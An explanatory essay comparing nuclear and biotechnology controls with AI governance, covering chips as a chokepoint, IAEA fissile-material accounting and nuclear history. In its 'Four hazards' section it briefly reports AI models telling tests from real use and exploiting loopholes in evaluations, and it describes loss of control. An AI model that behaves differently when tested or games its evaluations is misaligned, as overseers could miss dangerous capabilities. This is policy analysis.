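# Nuclear and biotechnology precedents for governing dual-use AI

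## The question and the background it needs

Nuclear technology and biotechnology both serve medicine and industry, and both can kill on a very large scale. Governments have tried to control nuclear technology for about eighty years and modern genetic engineering for about fifty. Nuclear controls focus mainly on bomb-grade uranium and plutonium, which inspectors can measure and guards can lock up. Biotechnology has no comparable material, and organisms reproduce and journals publish the methods, so its rules apply to experiments and the people who do them.

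Since 2023, people in the AI industry and in policy have proposed borrowing from the systems that govern nuclear technology and biotechnology. Whether that can work depends largely on whether advanced AI needs a scarce physical input that a few suppliers can withhold, as a nuclear bomb does, or spreads easily as knowledge and code, much as laboratory methods do. The answer could differ between building an AI model, which takes a great many specialised chips, and the period afterwards, when anyone who has the finished file can copy it.

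### Dual use, chokepoints and excludable inputs

A technology is dual-use if people can use it to do both good and serious harm. *One Study, Two Paths* takes its definition of dual-use research from a 2004 US National Research Council report, which describes it as research that someone could misapply to cause substantial damage to human health, agriculture, the environment, the economy or national security. Enriched uranium fuels power stations, and more highly enriched uranium can be used in bombs. In biology, a 2005 study done for protective purposes calculated how many people a small release of botulinum toxin at one dairy plant could kill. An AI system that writes working code for a programmer can also help someone write malware.

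The historian Elisabeth Röhrlich argues in *Can nuclear history serve as a laboratory* that nuclear technology has no clear line between peaceful and dangerous uses, and so disputes the idea that AI is harder to govern because it lacks one. In Röhrlich's account, most crises over the spread of nuclear weapons centered on opposing views of where the line ran, and states settled the question by negotiation.

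A chokepoint is a step or input that everyone needs and few can supply, so that controlling it controls the rest. Fissile material, the explosive core of a nuclear weapon, is the standard case. In biology, the manufacture of DNA to order is at most a candidate. The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2019), in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, suggested leaving that work to a few closely monitored providers instead of letting anybody buy a synthesis machine, which would deliberately create a chokepoint. For AI, the candidate is the advanced chip. In October 2022 the United States banned the sale of the most AI-relevant chips to Chinese organisations and restricted the equipment and software for making them.

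An input is excludable if its holders can in practice keep others from having it. Plutonium in a vault is excludable, unlike a published gene sequence. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry et al., 2024) treats chips as an input to AI that a government can keep from users, and data, algorithms and finished models as much harder to restrict. An input must be excludable as well as necessary to be a chokepoint. Every bomb-maker has to understand fission, but that knowledge is not a chokepoint because nobody can withhold it any more.

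### Fissile material, recombinant DNA and AI models

Fissile material can sustain a fast nuclear chain reaction, in which a neutron splits an atomic nucleus, releasing energy and more neutrons that split further nuclei. The important kinds for weapons are plutonium, which forms inside reactors, and highly enriched uranium, in which producers have greatly raised the share of the isotope uranium-235. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Fact Sheet* (2023) calls these two the essential ingredients of nuclear weapons. A bomb takes several kilograms, and both are difficult and expensive to produce. *The 2025 update on fissile material stocks* (2026), from the International Panel on Fissile Materials, puts the world's stock at the start of 2025 at about 1,240 tonnes of unirradiated highly enriched uranium and 570 tonnes of separated plutonium, with a significant fraction of each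 in weapons or available for them. Despite these large stocks, the materials are scarce in the sense that matters for control, because few can make them and those who have them guard them.

Recombinant DNA is DNA made by joining pieces from different organisms. Biologists learned to make it in the early 1970s, and could then create sequences that existed in none of the source organisms. When such a sequence is put into a bacterium, it multiplies as the bacterium divides. *Novel Technologies and the Choices We Make*, an essay by historians in Issues in Science and Technology, describes biologists' own worries that disease-causing bacteria might acquire genes for antibiotic resistance, or that a harmless microbe might acquire genes that cause cancer. The essay also notes that the wartime bomb project had produced its material at remote, secret sites, whereas recombinant DNA work needed benchtop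 apparatus in ordinary city laboratories. *Synthetic nucleic acids in a post-agent biosecurity Era* (2026) reports that reading, editing and synthesising DNA were once confined to elite facilities and are now increasingly done on commercial platforms and in university laboratories.

Developing an AI model takes chips, data and algorithms. The algorithms are the model's design and the procedure for training it. The model is a network of simple processing units, and its weights are the numbers that set the strength of the connections between them. During training, the chips run examples through the network, and the algorithm adjusts the weights when the output is wrong. The first stage, pre-training, uses the most computing power and takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of chips, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review by more than 100 independent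 experts. Developers then refine the model by training it further on selected examples and rewarding good answers. Building a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars. The computing power used for training is called compute, and the size of a training run is the total number of FLOP, or single arithmetic operations on real numbers, that it performs.

Running a finished model, which engineers call inference, requires the weights and some chips, but the training doesn't have to be repeated. Producing one answer takes a tiny share of the compute used in training. Across all users, however, running models consumes most AI compute, as Sastry and colleagues point out. Someone who obtains a copy of the weights can therefore use the model but cannot serve millions of people without a data centre. Some developers keep their weights private and sell access over the internet.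 Others publish open-weight models, whose weights anyone may download and which cannot be recalled after release. Another route to a model's capabilities is distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another and requires no copy of the original weights.

### From Joy's essay to an "IAEA for AI"

The contrast between weapons that need a rare material and weapons that need little more than know-how predates the present debate about AI. Its best-known statement is "Why the Future Doesn't Need Us", which Bill Joy, then chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems, published in *Wired* in 2000. The essay is about genetics, robotics and nanotechnology, the engineering of matter at the scale of molecules. Joy argued that nuclear weapons had stayed with large governments because they were complex and costly and the materials were hard to get. The newer technologies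 would need no massive research facilities, as The Register summarised his argument in *Sun scientist Joy on the future that doesn't need us* (2000). Joy called the danger "knowledge-enabled mass destruction", a phrase quoted in Princeton Info's *Manifest Technology*.

Joy also worried about self-replication. Unlike a bomb, which explodes once, an engineered organism or a machine that copies itself might keep spreading with nobody directing it. Joy proposed that scientists give up some lines of work, under a verification regime like the one for biological weapons. The Register called this impractical, and biological weapons were an odd model, since the treaty on them has no inspectors.

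*Don't Count Society Out* (Brown and Duguid, 2001) was the fullest early reply. It agreed that the technologies posed a profound challenge but objected to predicting the future from the technology alone. In 1974 nuclear experts expected the United States to have some 4,000 nuclear power plants by the end of the century, but it had about 100. Genetically modified crops looked unstoppable in the late 1990s, until protesters, regulators and shoppers intervened. Licensing one modified maize, StarLink, had earned its owner less than $1 million, while dealing with the contaminated crops was costing hundreds of millions. These are good examples of restraints on companies, which have customers to lose. They are less relevant to a person who wants to do harm and needs no market. The paper is also dated in one respect, because it included natural language processing among the technologies that are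 always just around the corner.

Bostrom later used a thought experiment to isolate the physical premise in Joy's argument. Suppose that in 1933, when the physicist Leo Szilard conceived of the nuclear chain reaction, anyone could have set off a nuclear explosion with a sheet of glass, a metal object and a battery. Szilard could try to keep this secret, but other physicists would discover it, and warning them would spread it. A government could close every physics department, but the dismissed physicists would try to work out why. If it banned glass, the existing glass would still be easy to find. Bostrom concludes that the world was lucky that nuclear weapons are hard to make. If that is right, treaties and inspectors deserve only part of the credit for the small number of nuclear states, because the difficulty of making the weapons also limited their spread.

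People began citing both precedents by name in AI policy debates after OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022. In May 2023 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told the US Senate that the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that nuclear material stays in peaceful use, was a precedent for regulating AI. In the same year the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with catastrophic risks, called for a pause in training the most powerful systems. *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance* (Vermeer, 2024), a study for the research organisation RAND, compares such calls with the voluntary halt that biologists placed on some recombinant DNA experiments in the 1970s.

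Hatz (2025) reviewed 43 works that compare AI to nuclear technology in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*. Critics of the comparison object that nuclear weapons are a narrow class of military device while AI has uses across the economy, that AI is digital and hard to detect, that private companies lead its development, and that people disagree about its risks. Hatz answers that the comparison can be useful even if the two technologies are not closely alike, because learning why a successful nuclear policy would fail for AI is itself a useful finding. That seems right, but it helps only if we can identify the feature that made the nuclear policy succeed.

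Vermeer partly does this by making the choice of model conditional. AI that poses serious risks, requires substantial resources and depends on physical assets that can be monitored may suit a governance structure like the one for nuclear technology. AI that poses great risks but is widely accessible may be closer to genetic engineering.

Vermeer's comparison also shows that Joy's contrast was too sharp. Vermeer describes genetic engineering as having low barriers to entry but also physical assets that can be controlled. Knowledge alone may not be enough in biology either. The first "myth" listed in *Synthetic Biology and Biosecurity* (2014) is that synthetic biology is removing the need for skill and so making misuse easier for terrorists. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* leaves open how much material barriers still hinder people seeking biological or chemical weapons.

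### Four hazards

People who cite these precedents often have different dangers in mind, and a control that works against one can be useless against another. Existing lists sort AI risks in several ways. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026), for example, uses five broad areas, from crime to catastrophic and existential risks, and leaves out military uses. Sorting risks by who or what causes the harm is more useful for a comparison with nuclear and biological controls.

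Joy stressed the hazard of misuse by individuals or small groups. Very few people would want to cause mass death, so the danger depends on how many people have the means. Bostrom notes that no non-state actor is believed ever to have possessed a nuclear weapon. With AI, the concern is that a model could supply expertise that a novice lacks. In 2025 several developers added safeguards to new models because they could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological or chemical weapons.

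Misuse by states is a different problem, because a state can build its own enrichment plant, laboratory or chip factory if it is willing to spend the money and time. Denying it access to technology delays this, but beyond that the controls depend on detection and on agreements that states find worth keeping. Nine states have nuclear weapons today, and state-associated attackers already use general-purpose AI in cyber operations.

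A licensed reactor can melt down and a careful laboratory can leak a pathogen without anyone intending harm, so keeping the technology from outsiders does little about accidents. Containment, training and procedures inside the institutions allowed to do the work are more useful. The AI counterpart is a system that fails in ordinary use. The danger is greater with agents, which carry out tasks on their own, because a person has less chance to step in before the damage is done.

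Loss of control means that AI systems operate outside anyone's control, with no clear path to regaining it. Neither precedent covers this well. Uranium does nothing unless people use it. An escaped pathogen is a closer parallel because it spreads unaided, but it cannot recognise an inspection. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, it has become more common for AI models to distinguish test settings from real use and to find loopholes in evaluations, so developers could miss a dangerous capability before release. The World Internet Conference report describes the conditions that could trigger catastrophic outcomes as insufficiently understood, which makes it hard to say in advance what an inspector should look for.

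### The four-part test

Four questions bring out the differences between systems of control, whichever technology they apply to:

1. What do the rules control: a material, a machine, an experiment, a piece of knowledge, a file?
2. Who can get it, and with how much money, time and skill?
3. How would anyone detect cheating?
4. What happens once it has spread?

The earliest attempt at nuclear control does badly on nearly all of them. In spring 1939 Szilard urged physicists to stop publishing on fission. When colleagues who wanted credit refused, he proposed that journals register their papers and hold them back until release seemed safe, and some journals did so. This restricted knowledge that any competent physicist could rediscover. A breach in print would have been easy to see, but unpublished research could have continued without being easily noticed. The Soviet physicist Igor Kurchatov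 and his colleagues also noticed that fewer papers on fission were appearing in the *Physical Review*, took this as confirmation that a weapon was possible, and pressed Moscow harder to act.

On the fourth question, Vermeer observes that failures to protect nuclear secrets were irreversible, and that nonproliferation efforts came to focus on things governments can monitor, such as fissile material, weapons tests and missiles. Police can recover stolen plutonium because it is a physical object. For AI, the answer depends on what has spread. A government can seize smuggled chips or wait for them to become obsolete, but it cannot retrieve published weights, because everyone who downloaded them can make more copies.

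## How inspectors account for fissile material

The IAEA checks nuclear material much as an auditor checks a company. The operator of each plant keeps accounts of its uranium and plutonium, the government reports the totals to the IAEA, and inspectors visit to compare the accounts with the material. Guarding the material is the state's job, and inspectors cannot stop a government that has decided to take it. Inspections are meant to make early discovery likely enough to deter the attempt. In its *Safeguards Glossary*, the IAEA (2022) accepts that absolute assurance is impossible and aims for "credible assurances".

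### From the mine to spent fuel

Natural uranium is about 0.7% uranium-235, and nearly all the rest is the isotope uranium-238. Processing plants concentrate uranium ore into an oxide called yellowcake. Conversion plants turn the yellowcake into uranium hexafluoride, and enrichment plants then raise the share of uranium-235 in it. The IAEA classes uranium with less than 20% uranium-235 as low-enriched and uranium with 20% or more as highly enriched. Fabrication plants make the enriched uranium into bundles of sealed rods called fuel assemblies, which operators load into reactors.

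Plutonium forms from uranium-238 in the reactor and comes out in the spent fuel, mixed with highly radioactive fission products. Operators can store the spent fuel or send it to a reprocessing plant, which separates the uranium and plutonium for further use. Inspectors worry most about reprocessing, because it yields separated plutonium, and enrichment, because it can yield highly enriched uranium. Some AI proposals liken enrichment to making advanced chips.

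Under the standard agreement, full accounting begins when uranium has reached a composition and purity suitable for making fuel or for enrichment, and leaves the plant or process stage that produced it. In practice, this usually happens at the conversion plant. Before that point, including at the mine, the state only has to tell the IAEA about exports and imports for nuclear purposes. This seems a reasonable place to start full accounting, because the IAEA estimates that a bomb's worth of material would take about 10 tonnes of natural uranium. A few missing drums of yellowcake therefore matter much less than a few missing kilograms of plutonium.

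The accounting ends when the material has been used up, or is so diluted or hard to recover that it has no further nuclear use. It continues for spent fuel, which contains plutonium. A state may also take material out of safeguards for a military use that its agreement does not forbid, such as submarine reactors, after making an arrangement with the IAEA. The Australian Permanent Mission to the United Nations, Vienna (2026) told the IAEA's board in *Agenda item 5(c)* that Australia is discussing such an arrangement for its naval programme.

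### The material balance

To account for fissile material, the IAEA divides plants into material balance areas, where the operator can measure all the material that enters and leaves and determine how much is inside. A small reactor may be a single area, while a fuel factory may have separate areas for powder handling and for storing finished assemblies. The state supplies the plant's design in advance, and inspectors compare the finished building with the drawings, because an undeclared pipe or door would let material bypass the measurements.

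The operator logs every receipt and shipment, along with less obvious changes such as plutonium produced in a reactor or material discarded as waste. Adding these to the last measured stock gives the book inventory, which is what ought to be there. Periodically, usually once a year, the operator takes a physical inventory by measuring what is there. The difference is the material unaccounted for, or MUF:

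MUF = (opening stock + receipts − shipments) − closing stock

Suppose a reprocessing plant starts the year with 500 kg of plutonium, receives 8,000 kg in spent fuel and ships 7,900 kg. The book inventory is 600 kg. If the physical inventory comes to 570 kg, the material unaccounted for (MUF) is 30 kg.

The meaning of that figure depends on the kind of plant. At most reactors and fuel stores the material consists of separate, identifiable items, and MUF should be zero. If it isn't, somebody has made a mistake or an item is missing. Plants that handle powder, liquid or gas almost never get zero, because some material clings to pipes and filters, where operators have to estimate it from models, and every weighing and chemical analysis is slightly off. MUF can be negative, meaning that the plant appears to have gained plutonium.

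Inspectors also have to consider that the accounts may be false, so they examine the records, count and weigh containers, take samples for laboratory analysis and use radiation detectors. A dishonest operator could remove material and alter the books to match, so that the loss appears as material unaccounted for (MUF) and passes for measurement error. The operator could instead leave the books unchanged, so that some container holds less than its label states. Testing MUF would not reveal that, so inspectors have to measure the container.

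Measuring every container is seldom practical, so inspectors take a random sample. The IAEA's basic formula for its size is

n = N × (1 − β^(1/D)), rounded up,

where N is the number of containers, D is the number that a thief would have to empty to get the amount of concern, and β is the accepted chance of missing all of them. Take a store of 200 drums with 2 kg of plutonium each, and let the amount of concern be 8 kg. A thief would have to empty four drums. For a 90% chance of picking at least one of them, inspectors must check 88. If the thief instead took 100 g from each of 80 drums, checking six would give the same chance of picking an affected drum, but the instruments would have to be good enough to notice that 5% was missing. For this reason inspectors usually split a sample between many quick checks, which catch empty drums, and a few precise ones.

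### Significant quantities and the time allowed for detection

The IAEA defines a significant quantity as the approximate amount of nuclear material from which it cannot rule out the possibility of making a bomb. This is 8 kg for plutonium, 25 kg of uranium-235 for highly enriched uranium, and 75 kg of uranium-235 for low-enriched uranium. The uranium figures count only the uranium-235, so the total weight of uranium is higher. All three figures allow for losses during processing and are not the critical masses for a chain reaction.

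The time a state would need to turn diverted material into the metal parts of a weapon varies with the form of the material. The IAEA's estimates assume that the state has already built and tested everything else:

| Starting material | Estimated conversion time |
|---|---|
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium metal | 7–10 days |
| Pure compounds, mixtures or scrap containing either | 1–3 weeks |
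| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium in irradiated fuel | 1–3 months |
| Low-enriched or natural uranium | 3–12 months |

Conversion times help determine how often inspectors need to visit. An earlier edition of the Glossary, quoted in *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection*, set the detection time at roughly the conversion time, but allowed longer where the IAEA had concluded that a state had no undeclared material or activities. The IAEA (2025) reminded Iran in July 2025 that the goal for one significant quantity of highly enriched uranium is one month, which is longer than the conversion time for the metal. If a state had prepared everything in advance, a schedule that met the goal exactly might therefore not reveal a theft until after the metal parts were finished. Without that preparation, inspectors would have more time to detect it.

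Breakout time is the shortest time in which a state could produce enough material for one bomb, before the conversion stage. It gets shorter as the state enlarges its stock, enriches it further or adds enrichment capacity. It also depends on what counts as enough. A state with 25 kg of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium already has a significant quantity, so by that measure its breakout time is zero. An analyst who assumes that the bomb-makers would want to enrich the uranium further would add the time that takes. Either way, the estimate depends on information about the stock and the enrichment machines, which is the sort of information inspectors collect.

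### What measurement error can hide

Averaging repeated measurements reduces random errors but not systematic ones, such as those from a scale that always reads 0.5% too high. The IAEA combines both kinds of error, across all the material that went in, came out or stayed, into one standard deviation, σ, for material unaccounted for (MUF).

The IAEA's standards for σ, which date from the 1970s and are based on operating experience, vary by type of facility. They are 0.2% for uranium enrichment, 0.5% for making plutonium fuel, 1% for plutonium reprocessing and 25% for waste stores.

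An uncertainty of 1% is good for a plant full of radioactive liquid, but at a large plant handling 8 tonnes of plutonium a year, it amounts to 80 kg, or ten significant quantities. The MUF of 30 kg in the earlier example is nearly four significant quantities, but it is within that uncertainty, so the plant may have lost nothing.

To decide whether a MUF is suspicious, the IAEA tests whether measurement error alone could explain it. It typically sets the limit at two or three standard deviations, which here means 160 or 240 kg. A lower limit would catch smaller losses but raise more false alarms, which put innocent states under suspicion. The IAEA generally keeps the chance of a false alarm to around 1%.

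With a 1% false-alarm rate and normally distributed errors, a test for losses at this plant would raise the alarm if the measured loss exceeded 186 kg. If somebody had taken 8 kg, one bomb's worth, an annual balance alone would have a 1.3% chance of raising the alarm, hardly more than if nobody had taken anything. For a 95% chance of detection, the loss would have to be about 320 kg, or 40 significant quantities.

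Losses are harder to detect at larger plants because the uncertainty grows with the amount of material handled. A fuel plant that handled 200 kg of plutonium a year with a 0.5% error would have an uncertainty of 1 kg, and the same test would almost certainly catch a loss of 8 kg.

### Seals, cameras and frequent measurement

One remedy is to close the balance more often. In near-real-time accountancy, the operator keeps a running record of every item and of the estimated contents of each piece of equipment, and shares it with the IAEA as the plant runs. If the 8-tonne plant closed its balance every nine days, each balance would cover about 200 kg of plutonium, and a 1% error would be 2 kg. The chance of detecting an 8 kg theft within one period would be about 95%, ignoring the error in measuring what is still inside the equipment.

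More frequent balances produce more false alarms. With forty balances a year, each with a 1% chance of a false alarm, roughly a third of years would have at least one if the errors were independent. Frequent balances are also much better at detecting a sudden theft than a slow one. Someone who took 200 g in each period would have 8 kg after 40 periods without ever producing a suspicious balance. The IAEA looks for this pattern by adding up MUF over successive periods, but systematic errors add up too. If the whole 1% measurement error were systematic, the uncertainty over the year would again be 80 kg.

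Seals and cameras show whether anything has moved. A seal shows that someone has opened a container or tried to, but it does not keep anyone out. The simpler kind is a wire or fibre loop closed with a uniquely marked body that inspectors can examine for tampering. Electronic seals monitor the loop continuously and log each opening. Cameras record the places where people could move material, and radiation detectors register material passing through an opening. Some of this equipment sends its data to the IAEA's offices, so inspectors do not have to visit to collect it.

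The IAEA says that these devices preserve "continuity of knowledge." Once inspectors have measured and sealed a drum of plutonium, an intact seal on their next visit means that the measurement still holds. At a reprocessing plant, a thief who took an amount too small to show up in the balance would still have to carry it out past the detectors. However, the devices cannot correct a first measurement that was wrong. If a seal is broken, inspectors have to measure the material again, but the break does not prove theft, since plant workers sometimes break seals by accident.

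Inspectors also check plants in person. For plants with plutonium or with uranium enriched above 5%, the standard agreement caps routine inspection at 30 × √L person-days a year, or 450 if that is higher. L is the largest of the plant's stock, its yearly throughput and its potential yearly output, measured in a weighted unit that equals kilograms for plutonium. For 8 tonnes of plutonium, the cap is about 2,700 person-days, enough for seven inspectors on site every day of the year. The cap for a reactor is 50 person-days. The IAEA normally gives at least 24 hours' notice at the more sensitive plants and a week elsewhere, but it can make some visits unannounced. It also inspects several plants in a country at once, so that operators cannot hide a shortage at one plant by borrowing material from another.

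In Iran, the IAEA lost continuity of knowledge after the attacks of June 2025. It estimated that Iran had held 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to up to 60% (Kelly, 2026, *Iran deal grants access to nuclear inspectors, IAEA chief says*). That would contain at most 265 kg of uranium-235, or about ten significant quantities. By March 2026, the agency had gone more than eight months without access to Iran's declared enriched uranium, against its goal of one month (IAEA, 2026). Its director general, Rafael Grossi, said in June that when inspectors returned, they would first check whether the seals were intact and whether anything was missing. Until they do, any estimate of Iran's breakout time depends on a stock whose current size and location inspectors have not confirmed.

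### Declared and undeclared material

The legal basis for most of this accounting is the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), in force since 1970. It recognises five nuclear-weapon states: the United States, Russia, the United Kingdom, France and China. All other members promise not to acquire nuclear weapons and to accept safeguards. Their agreements are modelled on INFCIRC/153, a 1972 IAEA document titled *The Structure and Content of Agreements Between the Agency and States*. A state that signs a comprehensive agreement on this model accepts safeguards on all nuclear material in all its peaceful activities, solely to verify that none goes into nuclear explosives.

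In law, the comprehensive agreement covers undeclared as well as declared material, though people often describe it as covering only what a state declares. In practice, the IAEA worked mainly from declarations, and routine inspections gave access only to records and agreed points within declared plants. The IAEA could ask for a special inspection elsewhere, but it had to consult the state first. MUF calculations are also limited to declared plants. They can show that material has left one, but they provide no information about a plant that is missing from the accounts.

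After Iraq turned out to have had a secret weapons programme despite its comprehensive agreement, the IAEA concluded that it also had to look for undeclared material and activities. It could do some of this under the existing agreements but needed new legal powers for the rest. In May 1997 its board approved the Model Additional Protocol (INFCIRC/540), which states can add to their agreements.

The protocol extends a state's reporting to uranium mines, which the 1972 model leaves out, as well as to fuel-cycle research that involves no nuclear material and exports of specialised equipment and of materials such as reactor-grade graphite. It also gives inspectors "complementary access" beyond the agreed points of the 1972 system. They can collect environmental samples at a location that the IAEA specifies, typically by wiping a surface with a clean cotton cloth. A laboratory then tests the cloth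 for traces of nuclear material that reveal present or past work there. Sampling across a wide area, rather than at a particular site, needs separate approval from the IAEA's board.

The IAEA says it now checks that a state's declaration is complete as well as correct. If it finds no sign that the state has diverted declared material, misused declared plants or carried out undeclared activity anywhere in the country, it can draw the "broader conclusion" that all nuclear material in the state remains in peaceful use. It can then relax some routine checks at declared plants.

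The broader conclusion and a material balance rest on different kinds of evidence. A balance has a standard deviation and a false-alarm rate, from which one can calculate how large a loss it would probably miss. No comparable figure exists for a hidden plant. The IAEA combines the state's reports with its own inspections, samples and other information, and judges whether anything is inconsistent, which can take years. According to the European Union's *EU Statement on Agenda item 5(c): Safeguards Implementation Report for 2025* (2026), the IAEA has drawn the broader conclusion for 75 states and is still evaluating another 63 that have both agreements in force.

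### The reach of the system

At the end of June 2025, 191 states had safeguards agreements in force, of which 144 also had an Additional Protocol and 47 did not, according to the IAEA's *Strengthening the Effectiveness and Improving the Efficiency of Agency Safeguards* (2025). The European Union noted that Guinea and Somalia brought both a safeguards agreement and an Additional Protocol into force in 2026.

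In 2025 inspectors carried out nearly 3,000 verifications in the field and collected nearly 1,000 samples. The IAEA maintained nearly 1,400 cameras, verified more than 24,000 seals and acquired more than 2,800 commercial satellite images, according to Xinhua's *IAEA safeguards symposium opens with focus on innovation, resilience, shared responsibility* (2026). The most recent count of sites is for 2024, when the IAEA made just over 3,000 verifications at more than 1,300 nuclear facilities and smaller locations. That averages a little over two per site, but the frequency varies widely, since a large plutonium plant can justify daily inspection while a store of a few items may need one visit a year.

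Inspectors check less than one might expect from the number of states under safeguards. Many countries with little nuclear material have signed a simplified arrangement, the small quantities protocol. Its original version restricts verification so much that the IAEA (2025) no longer draws any conclusion about the states that still use it. NEI Magazine's *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024* reports that India, Israel and Pakistan have item-specific agreements. Inspectors there check only the material, facilities and other items that the agreements name. In the five nuclear-weapon states, they check facilities that the IAEA selects from a list the government offers, and they do not check military stocks. IAEA inspectors therefore never count a large part of the world's highly enriched uranium and separated plutonium.

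## Where nuclear controls held and where they failed

Controls on fissile material have probably done a great deal to keep nuclear bombs from terrorists. They explain less about why far fewer states have the bomb than American leaders feared in the 1960s, because dozens of governments could have built one and chose not to. Inspectors struggled with governments that were determined to have one. They missed Iraq's programme for years, and in North Korea they found evidence of cheating early but could not stop it.

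### Kennedy's fear and the ten nuclear states

In March 1963, when four countries had nuclear weapons, a reporter asked President John F. Kennedy whether there was still any hope of a nuclear test ban treaty. The transcript, *The President's News Conference* (1963), records his fear that without an agreement there might be ten nuclear powers by 1970 and 15 or 20 by 1975. He said a president in the 1970s might have to face "15 or 20 or 25 nations" with nuclear weapons.

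By Vermeer's count, only ten states have built nuclear weapons. Besides the five the NPT recognises, they are Israel, India, Pakistan, North Korea and South Africa, which later dismantled its half-dozen bombs.

A good way to measure what controls achieved is to compare the ten states that have built a bomb with the number that could have, which Vermeer puts in the dozens. Kennedy's figure of 25 is a poorer benchmark because he was arguing for a treaty and describing what might happen without one. If scarce material or difficult technology had been the main obstacle, most states able to build a bomb would have done so. Most have not, so they must have had other reasons for not building one.

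Alliances are one reason more countries have not built nuclear weapons. A country under American protection has less need of its own bomb and more to lose by building one. South Korea and Taiwan both began weapons work and stopped under pressure from the United States, on which they depended for their defence. R. Scott Kemp, a nuclear scientist at MIT and former State Department adviser, argues more broadly in an MIT News *3 Questions* interview that most states facing no serious threat would rather keep their trade and security ties with countries that oppose the spread of the bomb. He adds that many seem satisfied with being able to build one if they ever need it.

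The political scientist Nicholas Miller argues in *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation* that a civil nuclear programme makes weapons work easier to detect and sanctions more costly for the country. This may be why nuclear power has spread much further than nuclear weapons, even though a civil programme gives a country many of the skills needed to build them.

The clearest evidence that politics matters comes from states that already had nuclear weapons and gave them up. Physical security and material accounting cannot explain those decisions. South Africa gave up bombs it had made itself. Knox and Squassoni (2021) point out that the collapse of the Soviet Union could have left three new nuclear states, Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan. All three had Soviet warheads on their territory, though Moscow kept control of the launch codes, and all three sent the warheads to Russia.

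Knox and Squassoni also report that most observers give the NPT the pivotal role in halting the spread of nuclear weapons. This is compatible with the political explanations, because a government will find it easier to go without a bomb if inspectors can assure it that its neighbours are doing the same. Safeguards may therefore reduce the demand for weapons as well as the supply of material, and it is hard to say how much of the restraint is due to each cause. The political causes can also weaken. According to *Toward a More Proliferated World?*, a study from the Washington think tank CNAS, the pressures towards more nuclear states include growing regional threats, rivalry among the great powers, and declining American financial power, which makes sanctions less effective.

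### Secrecy and the Nth Country Experiment

The United States first tried to use secrecy to stop other countries from building the bomb, and some American policymakers expected their monopoly to last indefinitely. Soviet spies inside the Manhattan Project, the wartime bomb programme, passed on details of the design, and the Soviet Union tested its first bomb in 1949. The philosopher Toby Ord, whose work Hatz reviews, concludes from this history that the key ideas of a secret AI project would also leak, even under security as tight as that at Los Alamos, where the bomb was designed.

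Spying saved the Soviet Union time, but a later experiment suggested that a country might be able to design a nuclear weapon without it. The National Security Archive (2025), which publishes declassified American documents, has collected the surviving records of the Nth Country Experiment. In spring 1964, the weapons laboratory at Livermore, California, asked two physicists with new doctorates, David Dobson and David Pipkorn, to design a nuclear weapon from published sources. Robert Selden joined them in 1965, and Pipkorn left the following year. They could use the laboratory's computers but no classified information. The weapon had to be powerful enough that building a few could change a small nation's foreign relations. The committee overseeing the work accepted only written communication, because a member's facial expression might have shown the physicists that they were on the right track.

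The physicists chose an implosion bomb, in which conventional explosives squeeze a plutonium core. They could have finished a Hiroshima-type uranium bomb much sooner, but thought implosion had more potential and was a more interesting problem. By December 1966, after about three person-years of work, they had a final design they considered credible without a test.

Whether the bomb design from the Nth Country Experiment would have worked is disputed. According to Dobson, James Frank, a senior weapons designer at Livermore, told the physicists that the explosion would have been "on the same order of magnitude as Hiroshima". The historian Wellerstein (2012), in *Re-examining the The Nth Country Experiment (1967)*, objected that this was a recollection from decades later, and that censors had removed nearly everything in the official report that could settle the question. In the surviving parts,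 the laboratory's reviewers wrote that their own calculations disagreed with two of the physicists' numbers and that confidence in the expected yield seemed unwarranted. Documents published in 2025 somewhat strengthen the case for success. Frank told officials in the late 1960s that the experiment had succeeded, and a State Department notice called the design workable, but the calculations behind those judgements remain secret.

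The experiment also doesn't show that just anyone can design a bomb. Asked whether any three physicists could have done it, Frank suggested not, since these three were in the top quarter of American physics PhDs. Frank also thought that stolen blueprints would convey some basic facts but that understanding was much harder to transfer. The National Security Archive connects this to tacit knowledge, the skill people gain by practice and that written instructions do not convey.

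Even if their design was sound, the physicists had done only the cheaper part of the work. An appendix to their report estimated that producing 50 kg of plutonium would require a 200-megawatt reactor and processing plants costing about $60 million at 1960s prices. Running them would take several hundred people, 100 tons of uranium and about $10 million a year. *The gas centrifuge and nuclear weapons proliferation* (Wood, Glaser and Kemp, 2008) also describes producing fissile material as the most difficult step. That made fissile material production the natural place to apply controls.

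### The Baruch Plan

American officials had proposed controls on material twenty years before the experiment ended. In March 1946, a group of advisers under David Lilienthal, working for a State Department committee led by Dean Acheson, published the Acheson–Lilienthal report. They doubted that inspectors could police plants run by national governments, because a government could use the same plant for electricity or for bombs. They proposed that an international authority own the world's uranium and run all the dangerous activities, including enrichment and plutonium production. States could keep safer work, such as research with small reactors.

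This would have made violations much easier to recognise. A national enrichment plant would be illegal whatever its owner said it was for, so inspectors would only have to find it. If a government seized one of the international plants, everybody would know, and other states would have some time to respond before that government could make a bomb.

President Truman chose the financier Bernard Baruch to present the proposal to the United Nations that June. Baruch added penalties for violators, which no member of the Security Council could veto. The United States would give up its bombs only after the control system was working, whereas the Soviet Union wanted to ban and destroy the weapons first. On the American timetable, the Soviet Union would have had to stop its own bomb project and admit inspectors while the United States still had the bomb. It would also have lost the veto that protected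 it in a United Nations where the United States had far more allies.

The Soviet Union rejected the plan, and the talks failed. Hatz reports two explanations. Boudreaux and colleagues conclude that the Soviet Union saw the plan as an attempt to lock in American dominance, while Zaidi and Dafoe give more weight to Cold War tension, worries about sovereignty, excessive secrecy and domestic politics. A different timetable would have removed one Soviet objection but might not have changed the result, because Stalin's bomb project was already well under way and international ownership would have meant foreigners running plants on Soviet soil.

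### The treaty bargain and supplier controls

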